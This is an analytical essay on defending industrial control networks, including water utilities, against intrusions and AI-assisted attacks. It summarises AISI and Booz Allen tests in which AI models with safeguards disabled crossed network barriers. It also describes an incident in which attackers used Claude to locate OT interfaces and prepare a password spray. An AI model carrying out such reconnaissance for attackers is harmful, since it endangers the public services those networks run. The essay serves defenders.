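The boundary between office IT and OT is a sensible place for a barrier. *Industrial networks continue to leak onto the internet* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a report by Palo Alto Networks, Siemens and Idaho National Laboratory, in which over 70% of attacks on OT started in IT. A Palo Alto executive adds that many organisations wrongly assume their OT is isolated. His company sells firewalls, but recent attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states support his claim. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that many of the affected devices were on the internet without good reason, had default passwords or none, and sat on undivided networks.

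Networks with barriers can fail too. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models in a test by the contractor Booz Allen got from the edge of a laboratory network to its control network in just over 16 minutes. In the historical incidents that Palo Alto and its partners studied, intruders spent an average of 185 days inside before the final attack. The test may overstate the threat, because a laboratory is easier to attack than a real plant and Booz Allen sells cyber defence. But if real attacks speed up by even a fraction of that difference, barriers will have to stop intruders before anyone notices them.

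The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder test on a well-defended simulated office network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took control of the network in every completed run. The newer model typically needed 15.4 hours and $168. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching. A mistake in a router's settings also let the models skip the outer machines they were supposed to break into first.

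That mistake makes the result weaker evidence about the models, but it also shows that segmentation can fail despite expert help. A specialist company had helped build the network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had helped review its design, yet it still had a gap. An operator therefore has to test its barriers by trying to cross them, because a correct network diagram doesn't prove that the router is configured to match it.

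In The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026), John Strand, who owns a security company, says operators can't isolate some old systems without serious operational problems. He thinks official advice often ignores this. The problem applies less to new AI components, because an operator can refuse to connect a new model to an old controller even if it can't isolate that controller from the systems already connected to it.

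### The attack on a Mexican water utility

In January 2026 attackers broke into the office network of Servicios de Agua y Drenaje de Monterrey, which supplies water to about five million people. Dragos published the main incident report in May. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* describes the attack as part of a wider campaign against Mexican government organisations.

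The attackers used AI as a tool and did not target an AI component. Dragos examined more than 350 files from the campaign, mostly AI-written scripts and logs of the AI's conversations. VPNCentral's *Hackers used Claude AI to identify OT systems* reports that Anthropic's Claude did most of the technical work, while OpenAI's GPT models processed the data the attackers collected. The AI created no new industrial attack techniques, but it saved the attackers from having to understand the plant. A Dragos analyst told Cybersecurity Dive (2026) that Claude identified the OT equipment and began working out ways in without any prior industrial context.

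Expert Insights' *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Adversary Map OT Path During Mexican Water Utility Breach* (2026) reports that Claude found a management interface for the control system and prepared a password spray, which tries likely passwords on a login. The attackers didn't get in, and Dragos found no evidence that they reached the control systems.

Separation between IT and OT probably wasn't what stopped the attackers. They found the interface from inside the office network, and a single password protected it, according to HeadTopics' *爆増するサイバー攻撃、魔の手はITだけでなく「OT」にも 元米軍のセキュリティ専門家が警鐘*, a Japanese report on a briefing by Dragos's chief executive. They most likely failed because they couldn't guess the password. It is unclear whether another barrier stood behind the login. If none did, one reused password could have let them through, so the case is poor evidence that segmentation works. It better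 supports using multi-factor login, because a guessed password alone would not have let them in.

### When can a person stop a bad recommendation?

Operators often rely on human approval as the last check. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that approval suits only some tasks. They describe four modes of oversight and match each to work in infrastructure:

| Mode | What the person does | Suitable tasks |
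|---|---|---|
| Out of the loop | Nothing in normal running; built-in limits and fallbacks apply | Balancing load on a grid within milliseconds |
| On the loop | Supervises, and can interrupt or take over | Predictive maintenance, steady operation |
| In the loop | Approves each important action before it happens | Restoring service, reconfiguring a network |
| In command | Sets the goals, limits and rules | Crises and disaster recovery |

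The scheme usefully counters the idea that human approval always makes a system safer. Nobody can approve an action within milliseconds, and a grid could fail while waiting for approval. An operator may also need several modes at once. For example, the water works could let the model make small changes to the dose, require approval for large ones and have managers set the limits.

However, Sharma and Pursiainen argue from existing laws, standards and research on crises, and don't test the scheme on operators. The scheme also requires approval for restoring service, when staff are likely to be under heavy pressure. Sharma and Pursiainen acknowledge that stress, too much information and bias worsen people's judgement. They recommend simulations, exercises and experience, which are expensive for a small operator.

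#### Time

The chlorine model makes 288 recommendations a day, too many for anyone to examine each one properly. If a works required approval for all of them, staff would soon be clicking "yes" automatically. If it required approval only for changes of more than 0.5 milligrams, there might be three a day, and an engineer could spend ten minutes on each. Nobody would review the smaller changes, so protection against errors in those would depend entirely on the other layers.

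#### Information

An engineer also needs evidence that doesn't come from the model. In an example from CyberScoop's account of the joint guidance on AI in OT, a model flags a strange compressor temperature, and staff should compare it with readings on the plant floor before they act. In the chlorine example, the engineer could see the storm by looking at the river, but not by checking a second screen that took its data from the same falsified sensor.

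An attacker may also forge the approval. Plant staff often approve changes by phone or radio because they recognise the caller's voice. One in five respondents to the SANS survey on AI threats had encountered deepfakes aimed at site staff. Calling back on a known number is a defence that takes little effort.

#### Practice

Staff who use a good model get very little practice at rejecting bad advice. If one recommendation in 1,000 is bad, an engineer who reviews three a day will see a bad one about every 11 months. Suppose the engineer rejects 90% of bad recommendations and 2% of good ones. Out of 1,000 recommendations, the engineer will reject about 20 good ones and one bad one.

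$$\frac{0.02\times 999}{0.02\times 999+0.9\times 1}\approx 96\%$$

About 96% of the engineer's rejections are therefore mistakes. Colleagues will notice, and the engineer will learn to accept the model's recommendations. The more accurate the model is, the stronger this habit will become. Managers make the habit worse if they ask staff to justify every rejection but no approvals.

Drills can counter this. A simulator that shows the engineer one bad recommendation a week provides about 47 practice cases for every real one. Managers also learn what share of the practice cases staff catch. Without that figure, an operator can't know whether human approval is an effective safeguard. No such figure appears to have been published for any control room that uses AI.

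### Running without the model

When staff reject or switch off the model, they need another way to set the chlorine dose. They could use a fixed rule, such as 1.5 milligrams in dry weather and 2.5 after heavy rain, or test the water and set the dose by hand. The fixed rule wastes some chlorine but needs no internet connection, supplier or learned model.

Few industrial sites are confident that they could run by hand for long. SANS asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could continue safely in manual mode, without central control, for more than 48 hours. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports that only 15% said yes, 34% said partly, and 40% didn't know. Every security leader in a smaller SANS sample expected the plant to keep running if attackers took over its office IT, but that is less serious than losing central control, so the two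 results don't necessarily conflict. A plant whose staff don't know whether they could run it by hand has probably never tried. The leaders said that only 58% of their exercises required plant managers and front-line staff to attend.

Staffing helps explain why 48 hours is a hard limit. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time people can cover. A water works with four staff could manage a weekend on long shifts but not a month. It could borrow people from a neighbouring works, but not if that works had lost the same model on the same day.

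In RAND's *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (2026), Pendleton and colleagues propose a reserve of people who could keep essential services going if AI failed. Their plan includes funded training places, incentives for experienced staff to stay, written procedures and regular drills. They point to the start of the pandemic, when American states called back retired programmers to maintain unemployment benefit systems written in COBOL, a language few younger programmers learn. Because a reserve looks wasteful until it is needed, they expect companies won't keep enough people without government help. They also worry that AI will gradually replace workers and leave fewer chances for people to step in.

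### Raising the weakest operator's level

Containment protects an operator's neighbours, but the people who drink a careless water company's water need that company to improve.

OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published on 17 November 2026, draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. It makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration on basic security, AI-enabled defences for OT, and resilience during disruption. They include better funding for operators with few resources and protection for old equipment that nobody can patch. The coalition mainly represents suppliers, and its members would sell much of what the new funding would buy. According to The Cipher Brief's *The urgent cyber threat that few in Washington understand*, the security companies Claroty, Forescout, Honeywell, Nozomi Networks and Tenable set it up, and it also includes major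 equipment makers. Strand doubts that operators can follow such reports but calls the advice good.

Pendleton and two colleagues write for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, after a year of research. One of them, Kolasky, previously ran CISA's National Risk Management Center. They tell governments and companies that operators should now apply established methods for adopting risky technology, before AI is so deeply built in that changing course becomes prohibitively expensive. This is plausible, particularly for fallbacks. A water works can keep its night shift trained for a modest sum today, but if it lets those workers go, it will have to recruit and train a new shift later.

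#### Testing together

Pooled testing lowers costs for small operators. Fifty water utilities with 3,000 customers each could share one specialist, which would cut the cost from $50 per customer to $1. A shared laboratory could attack a supplier's product on a test bench, look for unsafe files and check each update. Each utility would still have to test the product with its own sensors and documents.

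Shared laboratories need steady funding. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory helped CISA look for threats hidden on infrastructure networks until its contract expired in July 2025. Route Fifty's *Operational tech is ‘underprioritized’ in cyberdefense, experts tell Congress* (2025) reports that the lapse reduced the laboratory's ability to do this work. Operators that had dropped their own checks because a laboratory did them would be worse off.

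A laboratory's results are most useful if every buyer can see them, since one good test can then protect all the users of a product. But publishing a flaw before the supplier fixes it also helps attackers. A laboratory could tell the supplier first, warn operators privately and publish later.

#### Comparing notes

Many sectors have an information sharing and analysis centre, through which operators exchange warnings. For AI, such a centre could detect flaws that no single operator would notice. Suppose 20 utilities use the same demand forecaster, and each one's average weekly error varies by about 2 percentage points by chance. If a flaw makes every forecast 2 points too low, each utility sees an ordinary bad week. Averaged across all 20, chance variation shrinks to

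$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{20}}\approx 0.45$$

percentage points, so an average error of 2 points is more than four times what chance would normally produce. The calculation assumes that the utilities' errors are independent. Neighbours share the same weather, so a centre would need to compare utilities in different regions, or compare users of this forecaster with users of another.

Operators may withhold information for fear of lawsuits or bad publicity. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that the 2015 US law underpinning this sharing was due to expire in December 2026. Small operators can also lack the staff to read or act on warnings. The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, a cross-sector forum that exchanges information with these centres, had nearly 50 leading companies as members before it expanded in November, according to Business News This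 Week's *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs*. It also hopes to add small companies.

#### Money and conditions

In 2026, more than 100 technology, security and financial companies signed an open letter asking that infrastructure operators get wider access to defensive AI models, threat intelligence and other help. Advisers at the research firm IANS replied that the hard part is turning AI tools into readiness, which takes trained staff and sound basic security (IANS's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026)). A free model is little use to a waterworks where nobody has time to run it. Paying for an engineer shared by ten small waterworks would probably help more.

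A network's owner can also set conditions on connection. Before a wind farm joins the grid's communication network, for example, the owner can require multi-factor login, new passwords and proof that any AI component with remote access can be cut off. This needs no new law, and the farm has a strong reason to comply because it wants to connect. But a rich network owner could impose conditions that a small operator can't afford. The conditions should also bind the owner, since one of the weaknesses in Poland was in the shared network itself.

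### Comparing cost, speed and evidence

The costs and speeds below are rough judgements, since there are no public figures that compare these measures for AI components.

| Measure | Likely cost | Likely speed | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions and physical limits | Low | Days to weeks | Good engineering reasons, but no field figures found for AI |
| Segmentation | High in old plants | Months to years | Limited damage in some real attacks; failed in laboratory tests |
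| Practised fallback | Staff time every year | Months | Self-reported survey results |
| Conditions on connection | Low for the network, higher for small operators | At the next contract | Simple serial links helped in Poland |
| Pooled testing | Low per operator | A year or more to set up | None found for infrastructure AI |
| Information exchange | Low | Fast once members trust each other | None found for AI flaws |
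| Funding for small operators | High for taxpayers or customers | Years | None found for AI checks |

The evidence on fallback is among the better entries, but it is still weak. In the SANS survey of practitioners, 46% of organisations that tested their recovery plans every year and built OT into them expected to restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. The survey recorded expectations rather than actual recoveries, and organisations that test may also have more money and better staff. GHD's *Cybersecurity insights defining the future of operational resilience* cites industry data in which security budget size didn't explain why some organisations had fewer intrusions, but GHD is a consultancy that sells resilience services.

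American electricity is the best example of raising security across a whole sector. HeadTopics reports that the Dragos chief executive believes compulsory security rules raised the general standard there, and that companies passed the cost on in their tariffs. His opinion is informed, but his company benefits from such rules.

An operator with little money should probably start with containment, because it can restrict a model's permissions this week without anyone else's agreement. The two strategies also work well together. In the 20-operator example, barriers that stop nine breaches in ten leave a network risk of 3.8%. Improving the careless operator as well lowers that risk only slightly further, to 2%, but it cuts the risk to that operator's own customers from 20% to 1%.

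If a government programme has money for only half of the small operators that apply, it could test whether aid works by choosing recipients by lottery and comparing the two groups a year later. About a third of SANS respondents reported an OT security incident in the past year. If aid halved that rate, a study with around 100 operators in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Failures caused by AI components are probably much rarer, so studying them would take many more operators or several more years.
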